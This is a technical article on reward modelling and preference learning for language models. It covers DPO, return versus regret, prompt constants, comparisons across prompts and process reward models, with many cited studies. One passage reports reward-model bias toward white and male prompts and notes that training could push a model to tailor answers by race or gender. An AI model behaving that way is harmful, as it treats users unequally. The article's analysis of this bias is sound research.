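Here $y_w$ is the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one. This is direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model or a later reinforcement learning stage. $Z(x)$ would be very hard to compute, since it sums over every possible response, but it cancels out.

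Hejna and colleagues derive this loss from regret. In an appendix, they treat the whole response as a single action with advantage $R(x, y) - V^*(x)$. The $V^*(x)$ terms cancel, which leaves DPO's preference model. They therefore present DPO as a special case of contrastive preference learning, which they designed for longer tasks such as controlling a robot arm.

Rafailov and colleagues, in the 2024 paper *From r to Q\**, start from return instead. Applying the token-by-token cancellation from the earlier proof to a response's total reward, with the drift penalty included, they obtain

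$$\sum_t r(s_t, a_t) = V^*(x) + \sum_t \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

$V^*(x)$ again cancels in the comparison. Since both derivations lead to the same loss, DPO's success in training language models is no evidence about whether people judge responses by return or by regret.

DPO removes some of the freedom in the constant. A policy's probabilities must add up to 1, so nobody can add 100 to every log-ratio for a prompt. Hejna and colleagues count this as a benefit, because arbitrary shifts can harm reward learning. But the resulting constant contains no information about how good the responses to a prompt are overall. If annotators valued all four responses 100 points more highly, $\log Z(x)$ would rise by 100 and every log-ratio would stay the same.

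The comparisons also don't always determine the constant, because the probabilities must sum to one over all responses, including those nobody compared. Hejna and colleagues give an example with three possible actions, in which annotators compare only the first two and split evenly. A policy that gives the three actions probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0% fits these choices perfectly, and so does one that gives them 10%, 10% and 80%.

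The constant also explains why log-ratios can fall during training, even for responses people prefer. The language model usually starts as a copy of the reference, so every log-ratio starts at zero. Rafailov and colleagues show in the 2024 paper that the average log-ratio, weighted by how often the reference writes each response, must then fall as the two models separate. In the four-response example, this average ends at −0.78. B1 ends at −0.03, even though people prefer it to two of the other three responses, because the trained policy writes it slightly less often than the reference did. When the researchers trained a model to summarize Reddit posts, the scores of chosen and rejected responses both fell while the gap between them grew, so a developer who watched only the chosen responses could have thought training was failing.

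### Why token-level DPO has a different loss

Zeng and colleagues' method, token-level DPO, starts from the same preference model as DPO but has a different loss, because it replaces advantages with a language model's probabilities in a different way.

At each token, Zeng and colleagues' policy maximizes the reference model's advantage minus a KL penalty for that token. A token's value therefore depends on what the reference model would write next, whereas for DPO's best policy it depends on what that policy itself would write next.

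The solution has a separate normalizing sum for each partial text, where DPO has one for the whole prompt. Two responses pass through different partial texts, so these sums do not cancel between them. Zeng and colleagues remove them by subtracting an average over the reference model's possible next tokens, which gives

$$A^{\text{ref}}(s, a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} + \beta\, \text{KL}\left(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid s)\right).$$

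The first term adds up to the log-ratio in DPO. The second term depends on the partial texts along the way, so its sum differs between the two responses and stays in the loss.

In the example with four responses, continuing at random, as the reference does, earns more on average after B than after A. With $\beta = 1$, the policy that fits the preferences under token-level DPO opens with B 62% of the time, and its most common response is B1, at 46%. Under DPO, the best policy opens with A 67% of the time and most often writes A1. Each policy, used with its own loss, reproduces the 95% preference for B1 over A2 and every other preference.

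A reference model that continues at random probably exaggerates the difference, since a competent one would usually make good use of a good opening. Zeng and colleagues added the extra term partly to control drift more tightly, and they report a better balance between following preferences and keeping responses varied. Still, two designers who agree on the data and the preference model can end up with different language models.

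### Uses within one prompt

Whether the undetermined constant causes trouble depends on how a developer uses the scores. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) lists several operations and whether shifting all of a prompt's scores by the same amount can affect each one. The table adds more cases.

| Use of the scores | Effect of the prompt constant |
|---|---|
| Ranking responses to one prompt, or picking the best of several | None |
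| Training with a baseline for each prompt | None |
| Comparing two language models' averages on identical prompts | None |
| Choosing which language model should answer a prompt | None |
| Keeping the top 30% of responses from many prompts | Can change which responses remain |
| Accepting every response above a fixed score | Can change which responses pass |
| Comparing averages over different sets of prompts | Can reverse the result |

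A common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several responses to one prompt and compares each score with the group's average. Adding the same constant to every score shifts the average equally, so it has no effect. If the average weren't subtracted, the constant would still leave the update unchanged on average, but a large one would make individual updates noisier.

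Score gaps can also be compared across prompts. If annotators choose equally consistently on two prompts, a 3-point lead corresponds to a 95% preference on both. A developer can therefore select pairs with a clear winner from a whole dataset without knowing any prompt constant.

Comparing responses to the same prompt cancels only the reward shifts that are the same for every response. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) reports a test in which a reward model scored identical responses under two prompts that differed only in a demographic attribute. Scores were systematically higher under the white and male versions. The constant part of that preference has no effect on GRPO. But responses also scored higher under the prompt they had been written for, by about 0.09 points for race and 0.15 for gender. GRPO therefore rewards a language model for tailoring its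 answers to the person's race or gender.

### Uses across prompts

Suppose a developer wants to keep the best half of six responses. Four are A1, A2, B1 and B2. The other two, C and D, answer a harder prompt. C is the best possible response to that prompt and scores 2, while D scores 1.5. Sorting by return keeps A1, B1 and B2, while sorting by regret keeps A1, C and D, because C has a regret of 0 and D of only 0.5. Same-prompt comparisons fit both selections equally well, so the developer has to decide whether to keep the most valuable responses or those closest to the best possible answer to their prompt.

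The constants in real reward models are large. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured how much of the variation in scores lies between prompts rather than between responses to the same prompt. On HelpSteer2, a public dataset of rated responses, the share was between 34% and 64% for six reward models, but about zero for human ratings of the same responses. A fixed cutoff can therefore keep a very different share of responses on new prompts. Cutoffs chosen to keep 30% of responses in one half of an older dataset, HelpSteer, kept between 26% and 35% in the other half, but for five of the six models they kept between 46% and 60% on HelpSteer2.

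The constants are not random, however. In *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026) collected 32 responses to each of 4,000 prompts from each of five language models, and averaged the scores for each prompt. With one of their reward models, a linear formula that used only a numerical summary of the prompt explained 46% to 59% of the variation in these averages on new prompts. This is surprising for a reward model trained on pairs, since the training loss would have allowed any constant. The researchers speculate that a network that sees many prompts and only a few responses to each may learn a single scale because that helps it generalize. They used the predictions to send each prompt to a suitable language model. This is safe because it compares predicted scores for the same prompt, so the constant cancels.

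Subtracting each prompt's average score removes the constants, but it made selection worse when Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tried it on HelpSteer. They estimated each average from 12 separately generated responses, which, in the terms used here, turned the scores into advantages over the models that wrote those responses. The ranking within each prompt stayed the same. But when they kept the top 30% of all responses, the average human rating of the selected set fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4, for all six reward models. Selecting by the original scores had given average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection.

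The original constants therefore contained useful information about which prompts had received good responses. This does not show that the annotators whose comparisons trained the reward models were judging return. The researchers measured success by absolute ratings, which suits a score that measures return. A developer looking for the best available answer to each prompt would need a different test. The better ratings may also matter little for training, since language models fine-tuned on the two selections performed about equally well in a preliminary experiment.

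A more reliable way to set the constants is to collect ratings as well as comparisons. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small reward models on HelpSteer with a loss that pulled each prompt's average score towards its average human rating. They trained others with those averages shuffled between prompts, and others without them. At the larger of two model sizes, the models trained with the correct averages made a selection rated 0.118 points higher than the models trained without averages did. But the models without averages were slightly better at ranking responses to the same prompt, getting 76.1% of pairs right against 75.3%.

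Accuracy on held-out pairs is therefore a poor guide to how well a reward model selects across prompts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends also checking calibration and the behaviour of the finished system, and warns against reading the raw score as an absolute measure of quality. That warning also applies to a safety filter that blocks responses below a certain score. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains that a single score from such a model needs a separate calibration step before it can be read as the probability that the response is acceptable. Adding scores over the turns of a conversation raises a similar problem, because each turn has its own prompt and so its own constant.

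### Scores for unfinished text

Comparisons of complete responses leave even more open about partial ones. Choose any number $\Phi(s)$ for each partial text $s$, and zero for every finished text. Then change each token's reward to

$$r'(s_t, a_t) = r(s_t, a_t) + \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t).$$

The added numbers cancel as the values did in the proof, so the total changes only by $-\Phi(x)$, which depends only on the prompt. Every partial text can therefore have its own arbitrary number without affecting any comparison of complete responses. Rafailov and colleagues use this wider definition of equivalence in the 2024 paper.

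For example, openings A and B tie on return, but A scores higher on negated regret and B scores higher on the advantage over a random policy. On the log-ratio with a KL penalty, A scores 0.29 and B scores −0.41. All four versions fit the preferences between complete responses perfectly.

An ordinary reward model offers even less, because its outputs before the last token are not part of the loss. DPO's token scores are included in the loss, as parts of a sum, and they can be informative. Rafailov and colleagues took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and the position from entry-level to management. The token scores identified both errors. But they describe this result as qualitative, and it rests on a handful of examples. Such scores need to be tested against judgements of unfinished text before anyone uses them to stop bad responses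 early or guide a search.

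## Comparing responses to different prompts

If two responses answer different prompts, their start values no longer cancel. Complete responses still have end values of zero, and text generation still involves no luck, so the regret comparison becomes

$$\text{regret}(x_2, y_2) - \text{regret}(x_1, y_1) = \left[ R(x_1, y_1) - R(x_2, y_2) \right] - \left[ V^*(x_1) - V^*(x_2) \right].$$

The return model uses only the first bracket. The second is the difference between the best scores that the two prompts allow.

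Suppose one prompt asks for a summary of a clearly written article, and the best possible summary would score 9. Another asks for a summary of a garbled transcript, and the best possible summary would score 4. A model's summary of the article leaves out a minor point and scores 8. Its summary of the transcript scores 4.

| Prompt | Score | Best possible score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article (easy) | 8 | 9 | 1 |
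| Transcript (hard) | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The article summary's return is 4 higher, so the return model predicts that people choose it with probability 0.982. The transcript summary's regret is 1 lower, so the regret model predicts that people choose the transcript summary with probability 0.731.

The rankings disagree when the response to the easier prompt has the higher score, but by less than the gap in start values, which is 5 here. If the transcript summary had scored only 2, the article summary would have been favored on both measures, with a predicted probability of 99.8% on return and 73% on regret. A gap of 0.1 in start values changes the predicted probability by at most 2.5 percentage points, while a gap of 5 can change it by up to 85.

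Annotators' wrong beliefs about the best possible response also no longer cancel out. Someone who thinks a perfect summary of the transcript would score 6 assigns the transcript summary a regret of 2 when its actual regret is 0, and so prefers the article summary. Knox and colleagues point out that the regret model assumes people recognize the best behaviour when they see it, which is less likely where they have less expertise.

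Real prompts seem to differ in how good a response they allow. In *Instruction Quality Matters*, Lee, Lee and Chang (2026) sorted 1,500 instructions into three groups by clarity, completeness and similar criteria, then sampled several responses to each instruction. Both the best and the worst responses scored higher for good instructions than for poor ones. A reward model scored the responses, so part of the gap could come from its prompt constants.

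### The better text or the better job

An annotator comparing responses to different prompts may favor the better text or the response that does the better job given what was asked. Return takes some account of the prompt, since an excellent recipe is a poor answer to a question about tax, but it does not adjust for how good an answer the prompt allowed.

The purpose of the comparison sometimes determines whether to use return or regret. In *PrefPO* (2026), a language model compares outputs produced under two different instructions, then rewrites the instruction whose outputs it judged worse. The aim is to find the instruction that leads to better outputs, so return is the right standard. Under regret, a poor output would be excused because its instruction was poor.

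### Simulated comparisons across prompts

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that the Bradley-Terry model doesn't require two responses to share a prompt, and that comparing across prompts can produce better labels. Annotators make fewer mistakes when the scores are further apart. If the scores of responses to a prompt are normally distributed with variance 1, an annotator who follows the logistic formula picks the higher-scoring of two random responses 67.5% of the time. With a variance of 4, that rises to 77.8%.

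Pairing responses from different prompts widens the gaps in the same way, because the prompts' average scores differ too. If those averages are normally distributed with variance 3, a random cross-prompt pair differs as much on average as a same-prompt pair whose scores have variance 4, and labeling accuracy rises from 67.5% to 77.8%. Sun and colleagues prove that cross-prompt pairs are on average at least as easy to label as same-prompt pairs if the scores have a symmetric, single-peaked distribution and accuracy improves less with each further increase in the gap.

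This advantage depends on annotators judging return. If they judge regret instead, and each prompt's best possible score is a fixed distance above that prompt's average, subtracting the best possible score removes the differences between prompts. Cross-prompt pairs are then no easier to label than same-prompt pairs.

The researchers tested the idea on prompts from two public datasets, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness, with responses from six language models. They used an existing reward model as a simulated annotator to label 40,000 pairs, with deliberate noise. They then trained new reward models on these labels and used each to pick the best of 500 responses to every test prompt. The reward models trained on cross-prompt pairs picked better responses than those trained on same-prompt pairs. The benefit was large when the same-prompt pairs contained two middling responses,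 and much smaller when they contained the best and worst of ten. Pairs drawn at random were about as similar in score as the middling ones, so cross-prompt comparisons might also help with ordinary datasets.

Sun and colleagues' simulated annotator always compared raw scores, so their experiment assumes the return model and can't show whether people follow it. Real annotators might also disagree about which standard to use. The article summary leads by 4 on return and trails by 1 on regret. If half the annotators followed each standard, it would win about 63% of the time, and a reward model would learn that it leads by 0.5.

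### Asking people to compare across prompts

In *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*, Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues (2024) collected 2,000 comparisons from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and about 50,000 from ChatGPT. Some comparisons were between responses to the same instruction, and others were between responses to different instructions. The instructions came from a dataset of Reddit posts to summarize and a dataset of requests to an assistant.

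The workers judged whether response A answered instruction A better than response B answered instruction B. ChatGPT judged which response was better, using a prompt that listed accuracy, coherence and harmlessness as criteria. Neither the workers nor ChatGPT were told whether to allow for the difficulty of each instruction, so an annotator could have judged by either return or regret.

When both responses had won their same-prompt comparisons, or both had lost, annotators still preferred one of them in 71% of cases. When one had won and the other had lost, they preferred the winner only about half the time. They chose the loser in 19% of cases and called a tie in 28%. The researchers were surprised, but both preference models allow a loser to be preferred to a winner from another prompt. Suppose the best possible score is 9 for each of two prompts. Responses to the first score 8 and 7, and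 responses to the second score 5 and 3. The response that scored 7 lost its own comparison, but it is 2 points better than the other prompt's winner on both return and regret.

The annotators' explanations also don't show whether they judged replies by return or by regret. In one case, they preferred a reply suggesting that a scratching dog might have dry skin to a reply that declined to give a chili recipe, because the first at least answered the question. The refusal has a low return and a high regret, since a chili recipe is easy to provide.

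Annotators agreed with each other less often when comparing responses to different prompts than when comparing responses to the same prompt. Agreement fell from 69% to 62% for summaries and from 70.1% to 68.8% for the assistant's replies. The drop could come from annotators having different standards or from the extra effort of reading two posts instead of one.

To train on these comparisons, the researchers had to adapt DPO. A response's log-ratio in DPO equals its reward minus the value of its prompt, so using ordinary DPO on cross-prompt pairs would assume the regret model (with the penalty for drift included). Joint preference optimization (JPO), their alternative, scores the prompt and response together:

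$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(x, y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x, y)} = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log \frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)}.$$

The last term depends only on the prompt and can add the missing value back, up to a single constant shared by all prompts. JPO can therefore fit annotators who follow either standard.

With ChatGPT as the judge, a language model trained with JPO on same-prompt and cross-prompt comparisons beat the reference summaries 72.9% of the time, compared with 67.7% for one trained with DPO on same-prompt comparisons alone. JPO used about twice as much data, but it still reached 71.9% with the same amount as DPO, split equally between the two kinds. Bansal and colleagues also made cross-prompt pairs without annotators, by matching a winner from one prompt with a loser from another and labelling the winner as preferred. Their annotators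 had preferred such winners only about half the time, so many of these labels were probably wrong. The resulting model still beat DPO by 1.8 percentage points on AlpacaEval 2. Better training results are therefore weak evidence about how people compare responses to different prompts.

### How to tell return from regret

Same-prompt comparisons leave each prompt constant open, but they do determine regret, because the constant shifts a response's score and the best possible score equally. This suggests a test:

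1. Train a reward model on same-prompt pairs only.
2. Sample many more responses to each prompt, and estimate the regret of each annotated response as its distance below the best one.
3. Use these estimates to predict people's choices between responses to different prompts.

Regret-based predictions should work without any adjustment for the prompt if people follow regret. If people follow return instead, and some prompts allow better responses than others, these predictions should favour responses to harder prompts too often. Bansal and colleagues' dataset includes comparisons both within and between prompts, but it has only two responses to each prompt, so the test would require more samples. Even then, the best sampled response may be much worse than the best possible one.

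The clearest comparison is between the best response to each prompt. Regret predicts that people choose each one half the time, while return predicts that they choose the best article summary over the best transcript summary 99.3% of the time.

However, an even split would not rule out return, because a return model can fit it by giving both responses the same score. Choices between responses to different prompts can count against regret, but they count against return only if there is independent evidence that one prompt allows a more valuable response than the other.

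### Absolute ratings

Even when annotators rate one response at a time, sorting ratings from many prompts or training a reward model to reproduce them compares responses across prompts. On a scale from 0 to 10, one annotator might give the article summary an 8 and the transcript summary a 4. Another might give them a 9 and a 10, because no better summary of the transcript was possible.

Public datasets differ in how much ratings depend on the prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that the share of variation in helpfulness ratings that was between prompts was 26% in HelpSteer and about zero in HelpSteer2. HelpSteer2's ratings may have allowed more for prompt difficulty, which would reduce the variation between prompts. But the two datasets also used different response sources, raters and rating procedures, and the researchers could not separate the effects of these differences.

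Agreement with ratings can also be misleading when it is measured across many prompts together. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tested a language model as a judge on 5,000 prompts with four responses each. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels overall, but only 0.27 within prompts. Much of the overall agreement came from differences between prompts, which don't help in choosing among responses to one prompt. Selecting responses with the judge achieved only 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have achieved over random choice.

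Another kind of absolute rating comes from chatbot users' replies. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to infer users' satisfaction with each response from their next message, on a four-level scale. This produced 186,000 labelled responses, each with its own conversation history. They then trained a reward model to predict the level directly.

The choice of standard can matter a lot for refusals. Users often reacted badly when the chatbot correctly refused a request, even though no acceptable response would have satisfied them. The researchers corrected 572 labels based on such reactions. The smaller of their two reward models preferred a justified refusal in 90.4% of test cases with the correction and 28.5% without it.

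Peng and colleagues tested whether scores were comparable between conversations by measuring how often a response that pleased its user scored higher than one that displeased a different user. Their model did better on this test than reward models trained on same-prompt pairs, but its training labels and the test labels both recorded user satisfaction. The advantage did not carry over to HelpSteer, where Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that the responses Peng and colleagues' model selected had an average human rating of 3.24, about the same as those selected by their own six main reward models.

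### Finding mismatched prompts in a dataset

Prompts can differ even if a dataset lists two responses under the same question.

| What differs | How it happens | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Developers change hidden instructions between versions, or software inserts the date | The full input, including hidden text |
| Retrieved documents | A search finds different passages for the same question | The text of each passage |
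| Edited instruction | Someone rewords the instruction after collecting one of the responses | Edit histories and timestamps |
| Conversation history | Two models gave different replies earlier on | Every earlier turn |
| Shortened input | Software cuts a long input at different points | The start and end of the input each model received |

The most reliable method is to reconstruct the exact input behind each response and flag every pair whose inputs differ. Some differences will be trivial, such as an extra space, so it helps to standardize the formatting first and then read a sample of the pairs that still differ. Comparing only the first message is not enough, because different prompts can share one. HelpSteer2's validation data has 519 prompts but only 511 different first messages, according to Modrzejewski and Radzikowski. If the full inputs are gone but the same model wrote both responses,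 a difference in input token counts reveals a mismatch, though different inputs can also have equal counts.

Edited instructions are easy to handle correctly when the data is first made. Lee and colleagues had a language model rewrite weak instructions, and they generated both responses again after every revision so that each pair still shared a prompt. Pairing an old response with a new one would have compared responses to different prompts. Human reviewers judged that 88.4% of the rewritten instructions kept the core of the original task.

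What annotators saw also matters. Suppose a hidden instruction told one model to answer in a single sentence, but annotators saw only the user's question. They would judge both responses against the same best possible answer, so the start values would cancel in their judgements. The reward model should then also be given only the question. If it were given the hidden instruction too, it would be trained as if annotators had compared responses to two different prompts.

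### What to do with mismatched pairs

The simplest remedy is to keep only same-prompt pairs. This loses little data if mismatched pairs are rare and spread evenly, but otherwise it could remove, for instance, most of the examples that use retrieved documents. If every pair compares responses to different prompts, the developer needs to collect at least one more response to each prompt and pay for new comparisons. Those comparisons are also less informative if the responses are very similar, as Sun and colleagues found in simulations.

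A second option is to fit an offset $b(x)$ for each prompt:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \text{logistic}\left( R(x_1, y_1) - R(x_2, y_2) - \left[ b(x_1) - b(x_2) \right] \right).$$

The offset is zero if annotators follow return and $V^*(x)$ if they follow regret, so the developer doesn't have to assume one or the other. But estimating each offset takes data. If a prompt appears in only one comparison, its offset can explain the result regardless of the responses, and the comparison doesn't help estimate $R$. Prompts therefore need to appear in several comparisons, ideally alongside same-prompt pairs.

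Fitting offsets also discards information about which prompts received better responses, as subtracting prompt averages did on HelpSteer. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski repeated that subtraction on IFEval, a benchmark whose instructions a program can check, the share of selected responses that followed their instructions fell by 5.9 to 10.7 percentage points. An offset does not correct for differences between prompts in the spread of their scores, either. *InfAlign* (2024) reports that, in a test with 100 responses to each of 10 prompts, the relation between a response's score and its rank varied from prompt to prompt.

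The third option is to tell annotators which standard to use. This requires new labels, and regret takes more work to judge because annotators need to know what a good response to each prompt would look like. Showing them a strong reference answer helps, but someone has to write it, and a weak one makes every regret look too small. Some pairs may remain hard to judge under any standard. Bansal and colleagues give the example of comparing an answer about cooking fried rice with an answer about stealing a neighbour's wifi, and suggest pairing only similar instructions.

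## Comparing unfinished responses and reasoning steps

Two unfinished texts that continue the same prompt still share a start value, and writing them still involves no luck. Their end values can differ, though, because more could follow. The comparison becomes

$$\text{regret}(\sigma_2) - \text{regret}(\sigma_1) = \left[ \Sigma_{\sigma_1} r - \Sigma_{\sigma_2} r \right] + \left[ V^*(\text{end}_1) - V^*(\text{end}_2) \right].$$

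If the reward comes only with the end-of-text token, neither unfinished text has received any reward, so the first bracket is zero. The return model then predicts an even split between any two unfinished texts, however good or bad they are. The regret model's prediction depends only on the second bracket.

### Two openings compared

In the four-response example, openings A and B both have a return of 0, but their regrets are 0 and 1, so the regret model predicts that people choose A with probability 0.731.

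That prediction assumes that each opening will be continued as well as possible. An annotator who has read a lot of model output may expect a worse continuation, and one who expected a random continuation would lean towards B.

| Who the annotator expects to finish the text | Expected score after A | Expected score after B | Probability of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A perfect writer | 5 | 4 | 0.731 |
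| A writer who picks the better ending 80% of the time | 4.2 | 3.8 | 0.599 |
| A writer who picks it two thirds of the time | 3.67 | 3.67 | 0.5 |
| A writer who picks at random | 3 | 3.5 | 0.378 |

The choice of continuation and an annotator's mistaken belief that every text beginning with A is worth 100 made no difference to the ranking of complete responses, but both can affect the ranking of unfinished responses and reasoning steps. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives an example with a robot on a grid. People want the robot to reach a treasure quickly, and they compare a short path that ends at the left edge with a longer one. Those who think the left edge is a dead end prefer the longer path, while those who think a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, next to the treasure, prefer the short one.

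Pairs with one finished and one unfinished text cause a further problem for the return model. Suppose the complete response A2 is compared with the opening B. A2 has a return of 1 and B has a return of 0, so the return model predicts that A2 is preferred with probability 0.731. A2 has a regret of 4 and B has a regret of 1, so the regret model predicts that B is preferred with probability 0.953. The return prediction also depends on the prompt constant, which no longer cancels. Adding 100 to the score of every complete response would make the return model near-certain to favor A2, because B's return would still be 0. The regret prediction would not change, because the best score reachable from B would also rise by 100.

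### Responses cut off by a length limit

Training software that treats a text at the length limit as finished gives it an end value of zero. The cut-off text then gets its own score, probably a low one, and return and regret rank it the same way, as they do any complete response. This works if annotators also judge the text as ending there. But an annotator who sees a good explanation stop in mid-sentence may assume the display cut it off and imagine the rest.

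Suppose a long answer would have scored 9 if the model had finished it, but deserves only 3 as it stands. A short, finished answer to the same prompt scores 6. Annotators who judge the text as it stands choose the short answer 95% of the time, and annotators who imagine the rest choose the long one 95% of the time. If the two groups are equally large, the votes split evenly and the reward model learns that the answers are equally good, even though each group strongly prefers one of them.

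If most annotators imagine the rest, the reward model learns to give the cut-off answer a score near 9. A language model trained on this reward under the same limit is then rewarded for starting long answers that it has no room to finish. But a score of 3 is also a mistake if the finished product will have a much higher limit, because the long answer is then penalized for a fault that users would never see.

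Cut-off responses can be hard to find because software that formats training examples may add an end-of-text token to every text, including unfinished ones. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, for instance, assumes that every response ends with this token. It is safer to check the reason for stopping, which most generation software records, or to look for responses whose token count equals the limit. If neither the reason nor the limit is known, a cluster of responses with exactly the same length strongly suggests that they were cut off.

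If the interface shows only the first part of a complete response, the response is also unfinished for the annotator, and the reward model should read only that part too. A finished reply in an unfinished conversation is similar, because later turns may still raise or lower the total reward.

### Value and progress in a search

Developers often want to score each step of a solution, especially in mathematics. A process reward model gives a score after each step, whereas an outcome reward model scores only the whole solution. The underlying reward is usually 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, so the value of a partial solution is the probability that the model continuing it will reach the correct answer.

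When two candidate steps continue the same partial solution, value and advantage rank them the same way, because the advantage subtracts the same starting value from both. When they continue different partial solutions, the rankings can disagree. Suppose one step lowers the chance of success from 0.9 to 0.8 and another raises it from 0.3 to 0.5. The first step leads to the higher value, 0.8 against 0.5, but the second has the higher advantage, +0.2 against −0.1. The gap is 0.3 in both cases, so the logistic formula predicts a 57% preference for the first step when it uses values and for the second when it uses advantages.

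This disagreement arises only if annotators judge the last step alone, because the two segments then differ in start value as well as end value. If annotators judge everything written since the problem statement, each solution's advantages add up to its end value minus the value of the problem. Both solutions share the same problem value, so the one with an end value of 0.8 ranks higher on both measures.

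In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) studied which measure should guide beam search. In this method, a language model proposes several next steps for each partial solution, a scoring model ranks the extended solutions, and the search keeps only the best few for the next round. In one of their examples, ranking by value keeps a step that lowers the chance of success by 0.05 and discards one that raises it by 0.20, because the first step started from a partial solution that was more likely to succeed. Setlur and colleagues instead ranked by value plus a multiple of the advantage.

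On competition mathematics problems, this search was over 8% more accurate than writing many full solutions and using an outcome reward model to choose one, and it needed between a fifth and two thirds of the computation. A beam search that used value alone needed about eight times as much computation as this search. Advantage helps here because the search can still explore. The researchers used predicted success to pick the final answer, and someone with time to continue only one solution should likewise take the one at 0.8.

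The advantages came from a separate "prover", a policy that tries to complete each partial solution. Setlur and colleagues found that the prover must be neither too weak nor too strong. They built provers that make $K$ attempts and keep the best, which turns a success rate of $q$ into $1 - (1 - q)^K$. With $K = 4$, the increase from 0.3 to 0.5 becomes an increase from 0.76 to 0.94. With $K = 32$, both figures exceed 0.9999 and the difference almost disappears. Four attempts worked best in their searches. Their largest model, with 27 billion parameters, gained more from a prover with 9 billion parameters than from one its own size.

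Knox and colleagues define regret relative to the best possible continuation, which causes a problem when comparing reasoning steps. If only the final answer counts, a perfect writer can recover from nearly any mistake by noticing it and starting again, as long as there is room left. $V^*$ is then 1 before and after almost every step, so sound steps and blunders both have zero regret, and the model predicts that annotators will choose each equally often. Annotators who prefer the sound step must either expect a fallible writer to continue the text or value good reasoning for itself. A designer who wants to apply regret to reasoning steps therefore has to specify who will continue the text or include the quality of each step in the reward.

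### Correct steps and promising steps

Calling one reasoning step "better" can mean that it is correct or that it is more likely to lead to the right answer. Restating the problem accurately is correct but achieves little. A step that chooses the right method but contains a small arithmetic error is incorrect, though a later check may well correct the error. Both kinds of label are in use. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, treats them as separate approaches, while Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues note in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) that researchers use the name "process reward model" for both.

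The best-known correctness labels come from *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023). Its dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 human-labelled steps from 75,000 machine-written solutions. The labellers stopped at the first mistake in each solution. A reward model trained on these labels chose a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems, succeeding more often than either an outcome reward model or a majority vote among the solutions.

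Even these labels partly reflect value. A "neutral" step had to be correct and reasonable, but a "positive" one also had to make progress towards the solution. The researchers cared about this difference because solutions often got stuck in endless runs of reasonable steps that made little progress. This happened in an early phase of the project, when annotators labelled several candidates for each next step and the solution continued from a randomly selected positive one, or from a neutral one if none were positive.

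Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, defined the quality of a step only by whether solutions continued from it reach the correct answer. A language model finishes each partial solution several times, and a program compares the results with the known answer. The label can be the share of attempts that succeed, or "good" if any attempt does. With four attempts, labels of the second kind agreed with human ones on 86% of 160 steps from school-level problems. Reinforcement learning with the resulting step scores raised a small model's accuracy on such problems from 77.9% to 84.1%, compared with 81.8% when an outcome reward model supplied the reward.

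More attempts made the simple labels worse, for the same mathematical reason that Setlur and colleagues' strong provers were uninformative. If each attempt has a 10% chance of recovering from a flawed step, the chance that at least one succeeds is 34% with four attempts and 57% with eight. As attempts increase, the label moves towards $V^*$, under which almost every step is good.

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared three sources of labels by training a reward model on each and testing it in two ways. On ProcessBench, the model had to find the first mistake in a solution or indicate that there was none. The F1 score combines its accuracy on solutions with and without mistakes. In the other test, the model chose one of eight solutions, and the choice counted as correct if the final answer was right.

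| Source of the step labels | Labelled solutions or samples | Finding the first mistake (F1) | Choosing one of eight (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| A language model judging each step | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Success of sampled completions | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |

The order reverses because the second test measures only final answers. Models often reach a correct answer through faulty steps, particularly on harder problems, and a scorer trained on success does not penalize them. But the differences in the last column are small, and a simple majority vote did better than all three, at 66.2%. The 16-point gap in finding mistakes is much firmer evidence, especially since there were fewer human labels than labels of any other kind.

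Developers also need to treat the two kinds of score differently when combining them into one score for a solution. Multiplying the scores makes sense when each is the probability that a step is correct, but not when each is a value, because a value already forecasts the final result. For example, a solution with values of 0.5, 0.8 and 1 is certain to succeed, but their product is 0.4. Zhang and colleagues found that the last score alone worked best for models trained on sampled completions, while the product or the minimum worked better for the others.

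*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) reports that labels from sampled completions deviate considerably from human labels, regardless of how capable the completing model is or how many attempts it makes. Zhang and colleagues addressed this problem by keeping only solutions where the sampled completions and a language-model judge agreed on which step contained the first mistake. This removed about 60% of the data, but a reward model trained on the rest found mistakes far better than one trained on all the completion labels.

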